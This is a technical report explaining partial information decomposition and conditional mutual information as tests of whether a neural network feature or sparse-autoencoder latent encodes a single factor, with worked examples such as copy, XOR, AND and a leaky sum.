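# Partial information decomposition as a test of whether a neural network feature encodes one variable

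## Features, factors and the four parts of information

Partial information decomposition (PID) is an information-theoretic method for dividing the information that several variables, the sources, carry about another variable, the target. With two sources, there are four parts, or atoms. Redundancy is the information about the target that each source provides by itself. Each source may also carry unique information, which the other lacks. Synergy is the information about the target that is available only from both sources together. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, and researchers have since applied it to brains, gene regulation and artificial neural networks. In neural networks, researchers can use it to examine whether part of a trained network represents one thing or several.

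### Why one variable per feature

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from these internal quantities. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the field's goals, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their internal mechanisms and predicting their behaviour in unseen situations. These goals are much easier to achieve if the network can be divided into parts that a person can understand one at a time.

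Neurons, the obvious pieces to study in a network, often respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They checked whether some subtle shared property explained this and concluded that it did not, since the neuron responds separately to whiskers and to shiny car fronts. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make a computation harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be read separately. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small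 language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on synthetic data and found that a network can store more properties of the input than it has dimensions when each property is rarely present. The network gives each property its own direction in the space of activations. These directions are only nearly at right angles, so they interfere with each other somewhat. On this account, the meaningful unit is a direction, and a single neuron responds partly to many properties.

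It is hard to say what counts as one property. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of "feature" and commit fully to none. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, because cat and car seem to be features while cat+car seems to be a mixture. The second, anything a human can understand, is too narrow, because a network might learn a real regularity in protein chemistry that no human yet has a concept for. They lean towards the third, properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. The term is fairly clear when the properties in the input are independent random variables that do not interact in the process generating the data. In that case, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, one can confidently call a neuron that represents a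 combination of them polysemantic. Information theory is also most useful in this setting.

The literature uses "feature" for both something in the network and something in the world, so this report gives them separate names. A feature, Z, is the quantity being tested in the network, either a neuron's activation or the activation along some direction. A factor, A or B, is a labelled variable in the data that Z might encode, such as an object's shape, its colour, or the language of a text. The question is whether Z tracks A alone, both A and B, or some combination of them.

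Most current work on this question concerns a third kind of feature, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the numbers, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry in the list is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. Bricken and colleagues give a fairly convincing example, a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it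 is strongly active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model from Anthropic, and found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, for errors in code and for deception.

These are selected examples, and results in general are less clean. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write of SAEs and related methods that "in practice they consistently produce polysemantic features". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains one mechanism that is especially relevant to PID. The sparsity penalty favours having few active latents, so when two factors often occur together, a single composite latent that covers both can lower the penalty. Zhang and Wang (2026),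 in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that some look monosemantic on existing scores even though the latents that account for most of the activation are systematically less interpretable than the rest. They also point out that monosemanticity is relative to a set of concepts fixed at some level of detail. Researchers can check it directly when they know the concepts, but nobody has the full list for an open-ended language model.

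### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two separate fair coins have 2 bits between them. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

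I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The number of heads in two fair tosses has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Seeing the first coin leaves 1 bit, so the count and the first coin have half a bit of mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric and is zero exactly when the variables are independent, so it detects dependence of any shape, whereas ordinary correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. Two variables cannot share more information than the entropy of either one, which is one of the standard properties collected in *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026). A feature that is only ever on or off can therefore carry at most 1 bit about all the factors combined.

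Conditional mutual information is what one variable tells about another to someone who already knows a third:

I(Z;B|A) = H(Z|A) − H(Z|A,B)

Let A and B be two fair coins, and let Z record whether they match. Then I(Z;B) is 0 bits, because seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at one half, but I(Z;B|A) is 1 bit. Conditioning can also reduce the information. If A and B are two photographs of the same coin Z, then I(Z;B) is 1 bit and I(Z;B|A) is 0, since the second photograph adds nothing to the first. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) gives the general rule that redundancy between A and B makes I(Z;B|A) lower than I(Z;B), and synergy makes it higher.

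### What a single figure hides

An example from Bricken and colleagues suggests that grading features by how much information they carry would reward the wrong thing. They imagine a model with one neuron, which either fires or does not, and four mutually exclusive patterns in the text, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the model's prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated patterns, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. If the patterns are equally likely, the neuron that fires for one carries 0.81 bits about which pattern is present, while the polysemantic neuron carries 1 bit, even though it is the worse feature.

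The total also doesn't show how the information is distributed across the sources. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other contains the key, a reader learns nothing about the message from either letter alone but can recover all of it from both, which is synergy. If both letters contain the same unencrypted message, a reader can get all of it from either one, which is redundancy.

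Suppose the message is a single yes or no, each equally likely, and the key is a fair coin toss that determines whether the answer is flipped. The encrypted letter and the key each share 0 bits with the message, but together they share 1 bit with it. If both letters are plain copies of the message, each shares 1 bit with it, and together they still share 1 bit. The joint information is also 1 bit if one letter contains the plain message and the other is blank.

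### Four unknowns and three equations

Williams and Beer's proposal was to treat these cases as pure forms of parts that usually occur mixed. Take the feature Z as the target and two factors A and B as the sources. Write R for redundancy, U_A and U_B for the unique information of each factor, and S for synergy. What A tells about Z by itself must consist of what B could have told as well and what only A can tell, and likewise for B. What the two tell together is everything:

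I(Z;A) = R + U_A

I(Z;B) = R + U_B

I(Z;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which can be computed from the joint probabilities of Z, A and B. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives I(Z;B|A) = U_B + S. Conditioning on A therefore removes the redundancy and adds the synergy, which explains how conditional mutual information behaves in the coin and photograph examples.

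In the letter examples these equations settle everything, provided no part can be negative. For the encrypted letter and its key, R + U_A and R + U_B are both zero, so the whole bit must be synergy. For the two copies, the second letter adds nothing to the first, so U_B + S is zero, by symmetry so is U_A + S, and the whole bit is redundancy. These are unusually obliging cases, though. Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, state the general difficulty in a few words: "We have four unknowns but only three equations." (With three sources there are seven equations for 18 atoms.)

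An example with coins shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that I(Z;A) and I(Z;B) are each 1 bit and I(Z;A,B) is 2 bits. If R is some number r, then both unique parts are 1 − r, and the third equation makes S equal to r. Every r from 0 to 1 fits. Nor is this a mere algebraic curiosity, because quite different arrangements produce these same three figures:

- A and B are separate fair coins, and Z records both of them. On a plain reading of the words, each coin has 1 bit of unique information and there is no redundancy or synergy.
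- There are three fair coins. A consists of coins 1 and 2, and B consists of coins 1 and 3. Z records coin 1 and also whether coins 2 and 3 match. Either source reveals coin 1, so there is 1 bit of redundancy, and only the two together reveal the match, so there is 1 bit of synergy. Neither source has anything unique.

The mutual informations in this example are exact, so more data would not determine the four parts. That requires a formula for one of them, which classical information theory does not provide. Most proposals start by defining the redundancy R, and the other parts follow by subtraction: U_A = I(Z;A) − R, U_B = I(Z;B) − R, and S = I(Z;A,B) − I(Z;A) − I(Z;B) + R. A formula for unique information or synergy would work equally well. Williams and Beer proposed a formula for R, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since the method began, with no consensus on which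 is best.

### Co-information

There was an older way to compare redundancy with synergy, and it needs no new definition. Co-information is

I(Z;A) + I(Z;B) − I(Z;A,B)

that is, the amount by which the separate contributions exceed the joint one. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) traces the quantity to McGill in 1954, who named it interaction information, and the name co-information to Bell in 2003. Sign conventions differ. Williams and Beer use the version that comes out positive for synergy, which neuroscientists had long used as a measure of it, and the formula above has the opposite sign.

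Substituting the three equations into the formula cancels both unique parts and leaves R − S. Two copies of a letter score +1 and an encrypted letter with its key scores −1, as they should. But a score near zero may mean that R and S are both small or that they are both large.

| Case | I(Z;A) | I(Z;B) | I(Z;A,B) | Co-information | Parts, on a plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a letter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | R = 1 |
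| Encrypted letter and key | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | S = 1 |
| Plain letter and blank letter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | U_A = 1 |
| Z records two separate coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | U_A = 1, U_B = 1 |
| Z records a shared coin and a match | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | R = 1, S = 1 |

Williams and Beer give a smaller example with a three-valued target and two binary sources. By their measure, it has half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy, but its interaction information is zero. They conclude that interaction information confounds redundancy and synergy.

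The loss is serious for judging features. A feature that copies one factor and ignores another, independent one is about as clean as a feature can be, and it has the same figures as the row with the blank letter. Co-information gives it the same score as a feature that records two factors separately, and as one that mixes one bit of redundancy with one bit of synergy.

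## Setting up the measurement: targets, sources and test features

The PID equations hold whichever variable is the target, so a researcher has to choose the target to suit the question. To test whether a feature carries one factor, the researcher makes the feature the target and the factors the sources. The atoms then describe how the factors account for the feature's activation. To test whether a factor sits in one feature, the researcher makes the factor the target and the features the sources. The atoms then describe where in the network someone could read the factor. A network can pass either test and fail the other.

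### One factor per feature, or one feature per factor

*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) gives a natural example of one factor represented by two features. An object's orientation is well represented by the sine and cosine of its angle together, because similar orientations then get similar values. If the object faces north-east, north-west, south-west or south-east with equal probability, its orientation carries 2 bits of information. One feature then records north or south, and the other records east or west. Each feature responds only to orientation, and so carries one factor, but it supplies only one of the two bits, so the factor is split across both features.

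The opposite case is a neuron that records two separate coins, A and B, while every other neuron ignores both. Each coin is encoded entirely in one feature, but that feature encodes two factors. In both cases, each source has 1 bit of mutual information with the target, and the two together have 2 bits. These figures describe one feature with two meanings in the coin case, but two features with one meaning in the orientation case. PID figures are therefore hard to interpret unless the target is stated.

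Research on disentangled representations, which separate the factors behind the data, has names for both properties. Ridgeway and Mozer use "modularity" to mean that each feature encodes at most one factor, and "compactness" to mean that a factor occupies only one or a few features. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, independently defined nearly the same pair and called them "disentanglement" and "completeness". Trained networks, like invented examples, can have more of one property than the other. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot in varying poses and colours and scored four models from 0 to 1 on each property. The β-VAE scored 0.90 for disentanglement but only 0.76 for completeness. The teapot's angle around its vertical axis probably explains some of that gap, since even InfoGAN, which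 had the best completeness score, spread this angle over three variables.

Ridgeway and Mozer argue that compactness should not be part of the definition of disentanglement, because requiring a single number to represent an angle makes the representation less useful. Whether or not they are right, testing if a feature encodes one variable means testing its modularity, so the feature should be the target.

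A good score can be misleading when the target is a factor and the sources are latent variables. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) uses this setup, with one latent as the first source and all the remaining latents as the second. It counts the first latent's unique information as disentangled. This detects duplication that simpler scores miss. If a network stores every factor in its own latent and then stores them all again in a rotated mixture, no single latent in the mixture looks informative, but together they duplicate everything. However, the summary score uses the best latent for each factor and has no penalty for using the same latent every time. A network that encoded all its factors in one latent and left the others inactive would get a perfect score.

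The phrase "sits in one feature" can mean that the other features add nothing about A once feature Z is known, or that Z has information about A that the other features lack. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, require the first, I(A; other features | Z) = 0. Tokui and Sato's unique information measures the second. Two identical copies of A both meet the first condition, but neither has any unique information, because the other carries everything it does.

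Some studies, including *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015) and *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023), use a third arrangement, with a neuron's output as the target and its inputs as the sources. The atoms then describe how the neuron combines its inputs, not what its output represents. A neuron that detects whether the two halves of an image match may need a highly synergistic combination of inputs to represent that one factor cleanly. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) mostly take the neurons of one layer as sources and the next layer as the target, and they note that the decomposition depends on this choice of sources and target. High synergy in such a study is not evidence that any neuron is polysemantic.

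### How the list of factors changes the answer

With the feature as the target, we still have to choose which factors to use as sources, and the choice matters. Let A be whether an object is red or blue and B whether it is square or round, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose the feature Z is active for red circles and blue squares and inactive otherwise. If we code red and square as 0 and blue and round as 1, Z is the exclusive-or (XOR) of A and B, which is 1 when they differ. With A and B as sources, the information about Z is purely synergistic, because neither source alone provides any information about Z but together they determine it.

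Suppose we label D, "A differs from B", as a factor and use A and D as the sources. Then I(Z;D) is 1 bit, I(Z;A) is 0 and the joint information is 1 bit, the same values as for a feature that copies D and ignores A. The network hasn't changed, and A and D carry the same information as A and B, since B can be worked out from A and D. With these sources, a shape detector that simply copies B is the XOR of A and D, so the decomposition classifies its information as purely synergistic.

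The statistics of the data can't determine whether to use (A, B) or (A, D) as the sources, because if A and B are independent fair bits, so are A and D. Most PID measures are invariant to relabelling, and Liardi and colleagues describe this invariance as fundamental, but it doesn't determine the choice either. Relabelling renames the values of one variable, such as calling red 1 and blue 0, whereas the change from (A, B) to (A, D) replaces one source with a mixture of two. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general result, that learning disentangled representations from unlabelled data is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

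Listing every candidate variable as a source would make the test useless. With A, B and D all listed, the feature counts as a copy of D, since A and B add nothing once D is known. By the same rule, any function of the input could be listed, including Z itself, and every feature would pass because it is a perfect copy of itself. A long list is also impractical, because the number of atoms grows so quickly that, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables.

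So a researcher needs a reason to prefer one short list. In synthetic data, the obvious choice is the settings of the program that made the data. These are the closest thing to a ground truth, though *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets with such predefined factors. The choice is still partly a convention. Eastwood and Williams describe the teapot's colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, but a program that took hue, saturation and brightness could have drawn the same pictures.

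There is a causal reason to choose colour and shape as variables over "colour differs from shape". Someone can repaint an object without reshaping it, but can change whether its colour differs from its shape only by changing one of them. This seems a good reason for physical objects, but it is less clear how it would apply to properties of a text, such as its topic and tone.

Almudévar and Ortega instead use the task to decide which variables count as factors. They call a variable a factor if it influences the outcome of interest, and a nuisance otherwise. If the task is to describe fruit, then type, colour and size are factors, and shadows are nuisances. A list made this way depends openly on someone's purpose. I think that is a merit, but two people with different purposes may reach different verdicts on the same feature.

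The choice of factors could also depend on how the network itself represents them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) takes up an observation by Marks (2024) that directions for the XOR of two input properties are common inside trained models. In its toy model, a linear readout can recover both a basic property and the XOR of two properties, but the XOR needs considerably larger weights. In this rough sense, A and B are basic for the network and D is derived. However, a blanket rule against XORs would exclude truth in an example from the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. When a prompt pairs a film review with a claim about whether the review is positive, the claim is true if the two match and false if they differ. Truth is then an XOR-type function of the review and the claim, but few people would leave it off a list of factors. Using the network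 to choose the factors is also somewhat circular, because its own features are then judged by them.

None of these reasons establishes a single correct list. A verdict of "one factor" always depends on the list used, and it is more credible if the researcher fixed the list before looking at the feature.

### Correlated and omitted factors

Colour and shape were independent in the example above, but real factors rarely are. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a feature which records only a fruit's shape also carries information about its colour, because banana-shaped things are usually yellow. A rule that the feature must have no mutual information with any second factor would wrongly fail it. They require instead that the other factors add nothing once the main one is known:

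I(Z; other factors | A) = 0

Let A and B be fair bits that agree 90% of the time, and let Z copy A. Because A and B are correlated, I(Z;B) is 0.531 bits, which could be mistaken for evidence that Z also encodes B separately. I(Z;B|A) is correctly 0, since Z adds no information about B once A is known.

The experiments used 36 trained encoders for each of three image datasets and added correlations between factors to the evaluation data without changing the encoders. Minimality, the score for this direction, is the share of a feature's information that its best-matching factor accounts for. It kept a strong positive correlation with a separate measure of whether each feature responds only to interventions on its own factor. Most of the rival scores had weak or negative correlations with that measure, and these correlations varied considerably with the amount of dependence between factors.

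Conditioning does not fully remove the problem, because correlated data contain fewer of the cases that would reveal a mixed feature. For example, a feature might be active only when A and B are both 1. If A and B are independent fair bits, B adds 0.5 bits of information about the feature once A is known. If A and B agree 90% of the time, B adds only 0.23 bits, although the feature follows the same rule. If they always agree, B adds nothing, and no statistic can distinguish the feature from a copy of A or B. When researchers can construct the data, it is better to vary the factors independently.

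Omitted factors can mislead in both directions. If Z records A and also some unlisted C, independent of A and B, then its figures for A and B are those of a clean copy. The feature's entropy gives a warning, since the atoms need not account for all of it:

H(Z) = R + U_A + U_B + S + H(Z|A,B)

*Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) similarly splits the entropy of a single neuron's output into five components. Here the last term is 1 bit if C is a fair coin, so the listed factors don't explain half of the information in the feature. That half may come from a missing factor, noise, or finer gradations of A than the labels capture. Minimality includes this remainder without needing labels for it. When Almudévar and Ortega added random nuisances to constructed representations, minimality was the only score they compared that changed.

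Omitting a factor from the list can also make a feature that carries only one factor look mixed. Suppose a feature detects bananas perfectly in a dataset where half the pictures show bananas, but the list contains only "yellow" and "curved". Each label matches the presence of a banana 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each label alone provides 0.531 bits of information about the feature, and the two together provide 0.742 bits, so "curved" adds 0.211 bits even when "yellow" is known. The feature fails the test for carrying one factor because "banana" is missing from the list.

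### Five test features

We don't know in advance what a trained feature encodes, so constructed features with known encodings are useful for comparing methods. In the first four, A and B are independent fair bits. The copy, Z = A, encodes only one variable. The pair, Z = (A,B), is the simplest polysemantic feature. A single neuron can implement it with four activation levels, for instance 2A + B, because relabeling distinct values one-to-one doesn't change mutual information. Its name in the PID literature is the "two-bit copy", which is easy to confuse with the copy defined here. AND is 1 only when both bits are 1, like a latent that responds to red squares but not to other red things or other squares. XOR is 1 when the bits differ.

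The fifth feature, the leaky sum, mostly follows A with some interference from B, which is closer to what superposition might produce. A and B are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and Z = A + 0.3B + noise, where the noise is an independent Gaussian with variance 0.1. Without noise, A and B would determine a continuous Z exactly, and the joint information would be infinite.

| Feature | I(Z;A) | I(Z;B) | I(Z;A,B) |
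|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky sum | 1.323 | 0.057 | 1.786 |

The AND row follows from the definition of entropy. Z is 1 in one of four equally likely cases, so

H(Z) = ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂(4/3) = 0.5 + 0.311 = 0.811

A and B together determine Z, so the joint information equals Z's entropy, 0.811 bits. If we know only A, no uncertainty remains when A is 0, because Z must be 0, but 1 bit remains when A is 1, because Z then equals B. The average is H(Z|A) = 0.5 bits, so I(Z;A) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. By symmetry, I(Z;B) is the same.

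For the leaky sum, the entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe·v). Subtracting one such entropy from another cancels the constants, so the information is half the logarithm of a ratio of variances: the variance of Z before learning something, divided by the variance that remains afterwards. Independent variances add, and multiplying B by 0.3 multiplies its variance by 0.09. Z therefore has variance 1 + 0.09 + 0.1 = 1.19. Knowing A leaves 0.19, knowing B leaves 1.1, and knowing both leaves only the noise, 0.1:

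I(Z;A) = ½ log₂(1.19/0.19) = 1.323

I(Z;B) = ½ log₂(1.19/1.1) = 0.057

I(Z;A,B) = ½ log₂(1.19/0.1) = 1.786

B looks negligible by itself, but adding it to A raises the total by 0.463 bits, because the variation in A hides B's contribution until A is known.

A score that uses only the first two columns would not detect this. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score compares a feature's mutual information with each factor separately. On these figures, the leaky sum scores 0.998 out of 1, almost the same as the copy. The pair and AND both score 0, and the score for XOR is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

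The classification of the leaky sum depends on the list of factors, as it does for XOR. Eastwood and Williams warn that if the data depend on a linear combination of factors with a spherically symmetric distribution, one can recover those factors only up to a rotation. Independent Gaussians of equal variance have such a distribution. Rotating A and B by about 17° gives two new independent factors, one of which is proportional to A + 0.3B. That factor has all 1.786 bits of information about Z and the other has none, so with the rotated list the leaky sum is a noisy copy of one factor.

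## What can be decided without choosing a redundancy measure

The three PID equations leave one atom free, but they fix certain sums and differences of atoms, which are therefore the same under every redundancy measure that satisfies the equations. The most useful of these for judging a feature is the sum of B's unique information and the synergy. This sum is a conditional mutual information, so a researcher can compute it without choosing a redundancy measure.

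### What a second factor adds

Subtracting what A gives alone from the joint information leaves I(Z;B|A) = U_B + S.

*Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018) describes unique information in two equivalent ways, as conditional mutual information minus synergy or as mutual information minus redundancy.

The condition for a value of zero doesn't involve the atoms at all. Written out in probabilities, the quantity is

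I(Z;B|A) = Σ p(a,b) Σ p(z|a,b) log₂ [p(z|a,b) / p(z|a)]

where the outer sum runs over the combinations of A and B and the inner sum over the values of Z. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of Z, one for someone who knows both factors and one for someone who knows only A. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So I(Z;B|A) is zero exactly when, among cases with the same A, changing B makes no difference to how Z is distributed. If A is colour and B is shape, the feature must respond to red squares just as it does to red circles, and likewise for blue ones.

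The values for the five test features follow from their mutual informations:

| Feature | Bits that B adds, given A | Bits that A adds, given B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 1 |
| Pair | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky sum | 0.463 | 1.730 |

Only the copy has a zero, so it is the only one of the five that encodes a single factor from this list. The leaky sum fails this test, although its score on Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity measure is nearly the same as the copy's. To pass, a feature needs a zero in one column and a positive value in the other, because a feature that never changes has zeros in both, and so does a feature that encodes only an unlisted factor independent of A and B.

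The size of a non-zero value measures how well someone could read B from the feature, which is different from how much B moves it. For the leaky sum, the value is ½ log₂(0.19/0.1), which depends on the variance that B contributes relative to the noise variance and not on A's weight. With B's weight held at 0.3, B would add 1.661 bits if the noise variance were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and 0.062 bits if it were 1. Without any noise, even a weight of 0.001 would make the value infinite.

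With more than two factors, the test is whether all the factors other than A jointly add information about Z given A. Testing them one at a time isn't enough. For example, if A, B and C are independent fair bits and Z = A + (B XOR C), neither B nor C alone adds information about Z given A, but the two together do.

### Separate or joint encoding

A positive value shows that B matters but not how. The pair and XOR both have 1 bit in each column, although the pair records both factors and XOR records only whether they differ.

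Banerjee and colleagues use a problem from cryptography to show that this difference has practical consequences. Alice sees the feature Z, Bob sees the factor B, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees the factor A. Alice and Bob want to agree on a secret key over a public channel. If Z is the XOR of A and B, Alice and Bob hold independent bits and can't produce a key. If Z is the pair (A, B), they both know B and Eve doesn't, so they share a 1-bit secret. I(Z;B|A) is 1 bit in both cases.

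Here the mutual informations are enough to distinguish the pair from XOR, since each factor alone gives 1 bit about the pair and nothing about XOR. They can't distinguish the pair from the feature in the earlier coin example, which records a shared coin and whether two other coins match, because all three mutual informations are the same for both. The two features still differ in their joint probabilities. If Alice holds the coin feature, all she has in common with Bob is the shared coin, which Eve also sees, so no key is possible.

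### Bad labels and overlapping factors

Mistakes in the labels for A can make a clean feature fail the test. Suppose that Z copies A exactly, B agrees with A 90% of the time, and 10% of the labels for A are wrong, independently. Given the labels, B adds 0.211 bits about Z (the arithmetic is the same as for the banana detector), because it helps to correct the labelling mistakes. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, B adds 0.025 bits. If A and B are independent, B adds nothing however many labels are wrong, because it carries no information about A.

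Errors in B's labels have the opposite effect and make a real dependence look weaker. If Z is the XOR of two independent fair bits, A and B, and 10% of B's labels are wrong, the information those labels add about Z once A is known falls from 1 bit to 0.531 bits.

Mixed features are also hard to detect when the factors nearly coincide, because I(Z;B|A) can't exceed H(B|A), the uncertainty left in B once A is known. If A and B are fair bits that agree 99% of the time, H(B|A) is only 0.081 bits. I(Z;B|A) is then 0.081 bits for XOR and 0.040 bits for AND, so a researcher who treated anything under 0.1 bits as zero would wrongly conclude that both features encode one variable. Dividing by H(B|A) mostly fixes this. AND then scores 0.5 and XOR scores 1 whether the factors agree 50%, 90% or 99% of the time, and a copy of A scores 0. But at 99% agreement the score depends entirely on the 1% of cases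 where the factors disagree, so it is vulnerable to sampling error.

### How far the equations narrow each atom

If no atom can be negative, the equations also confine each atom to a range. R is part of both I(Z;A) and I(Z;B), so it can't exceed the smaller of them. Write C for the co-information, I(Z;A) + I(Z;B) − I(Z;A,B). Since R − S = C, R is at least C and S is at least −C. Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A gives U_A − U_B = I(Z;A) − I(Z;B), so U_A is at least that difference. Substituting the limits on R into U_A = I(Z;A) − R and S = R − C gives the rest:

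max(0, I(Z;A) − I(Z;B)) ≤ U_A ≤ I(Z;A) − max(0, C)

max(0, C) ≤ R ≤ min(I(Z;A), I(Z;B))

max(0, −C) ≤ S ≤ min(I(Z;A), I(Z;B)) − C

The bounds for U_B are the same with A and B exchanged. Tokui and Sato derived these bounds for a factor as the target, and the algebra is the same when the target is a feature. For the test features they give:

| Feature | R | U_A | U_B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
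| Pair | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| AND | 0 to 0.311 | 0 to 0.311 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky sum | 0 to 0.057 | 1.267 to 1.323 | 0 to 0.057 | 0.406 to 0.463 |

The four ranges in a row all have the same width, because fixing R determines the other three atoms. That width is the smallest of I(Z;A), I(Z;B), I(Z;A|B) and I(Z;B|A). If any of those is zero, the equations and non-negativity determine the whole decomposition, which is why the copy and XOR have no ranges. Two non-negative measures can differ by at most 0.057 bits on any atom of the leaky sum, because B alone gives so little information about it. So the choice of redundancy measure makes little difference for a feature that one factor dominates.

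The choice of redundancy measure matters most for the pair, where the bounds allow anything from 0 to 1 bit of redundancy and published measures give both extremes. *Intersection Information based on Common Randomness* (2013) reports that Williams and Beer's original formula gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for this case, while its own measure gives 2 bits of unique information. Conditional mutual information already shows that the pair isn't a one-factor feature, so the choice affects only how the information is divided into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

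One further assumption determines the decomposition of AND. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) argue in *Quantifying unique information* that if a source has unique information about the target, someone who sees that source must be able to do better in some decision than someone who sees the other. Whether such a decision exists depends only on how each source separately relates to the target, so they assume that the amount of unique information also depends only on those two relations. In AND, A and B relate to Z in the same way, since each is always 1 when Z is 1 and is 1 a third of the time when Z is 0. Neither has an advantage in predicting Z, so neither has unique information. That leaves R = 0.311 and S = 0.5.

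The assumption doesn't narrow the range for the pair. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, unique information is at most the lowest value of I(Z;A|B) among all joint distributions with the same two source–target relations. For the pair, Z determines both factors, so only one such distribution exists, and the upper limit is 1 bit, which the simpler bounds already allowed.

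All these ranges assume non-negative atoms, but some of the rival measures allow negative ones. Under such a measure, the sums and differences still hold. The leaky sum's synergy must still exceed its redundancy by 0.406 bits, but if its redundancy were −0.1 bits, its synergy would be only 0.306. The test for I(Z;B|A) = 0 isn't affected, though at zero U_B and S could then cancel instead of both being zero.

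### Synergy from simple addition

At least 23% of the information that the two factors give about the leaky sum is synergistic, even though the factors don't interact. Raising B by 1 raises Z by 0.3, whatever A is.

The explanation is that A acts as noise for anyone trying to relate B to Z, and only someone who knows A can subtract it. Another form of co-information makes the point general:

C = I(A;B) − I(A;B|Z)

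If factors A and B are independent, I(A;B) is zero, so S − R = I(A;B|Z). Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy whenever learning the feature's value makes the two factors dependent, as it does when the feature is a sum. For example, if a leaky sum is 2 and A is 2.5, B is probably negative.

The effect is larger when the weights are equal. If Z = A + B + noise, with the same noise variance of 0.1, each factor alone gives 0.466 bits of information about Z and the two together give 2.196 bits. At least 1.263 bits, or 58% of the total, must then be synergy.

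A weighted sum of two independent fair bits can have more synergy than redundancy, or equal amounts of each, depending on the weights. For Z = A + B, which counts how many of the bits are 1, each bit alone gives half a bit of information about Z and the two together give 1.5 bits, so synergy exceeds redundancy by half a bit. This excess arises because the count has the same value for (0,1) and (1,0). The sum 2A + B has a different value for each of the four combinations, so it is equivalent to the pair (A, B), and its synergy and redundancy are equal and may both be zero.

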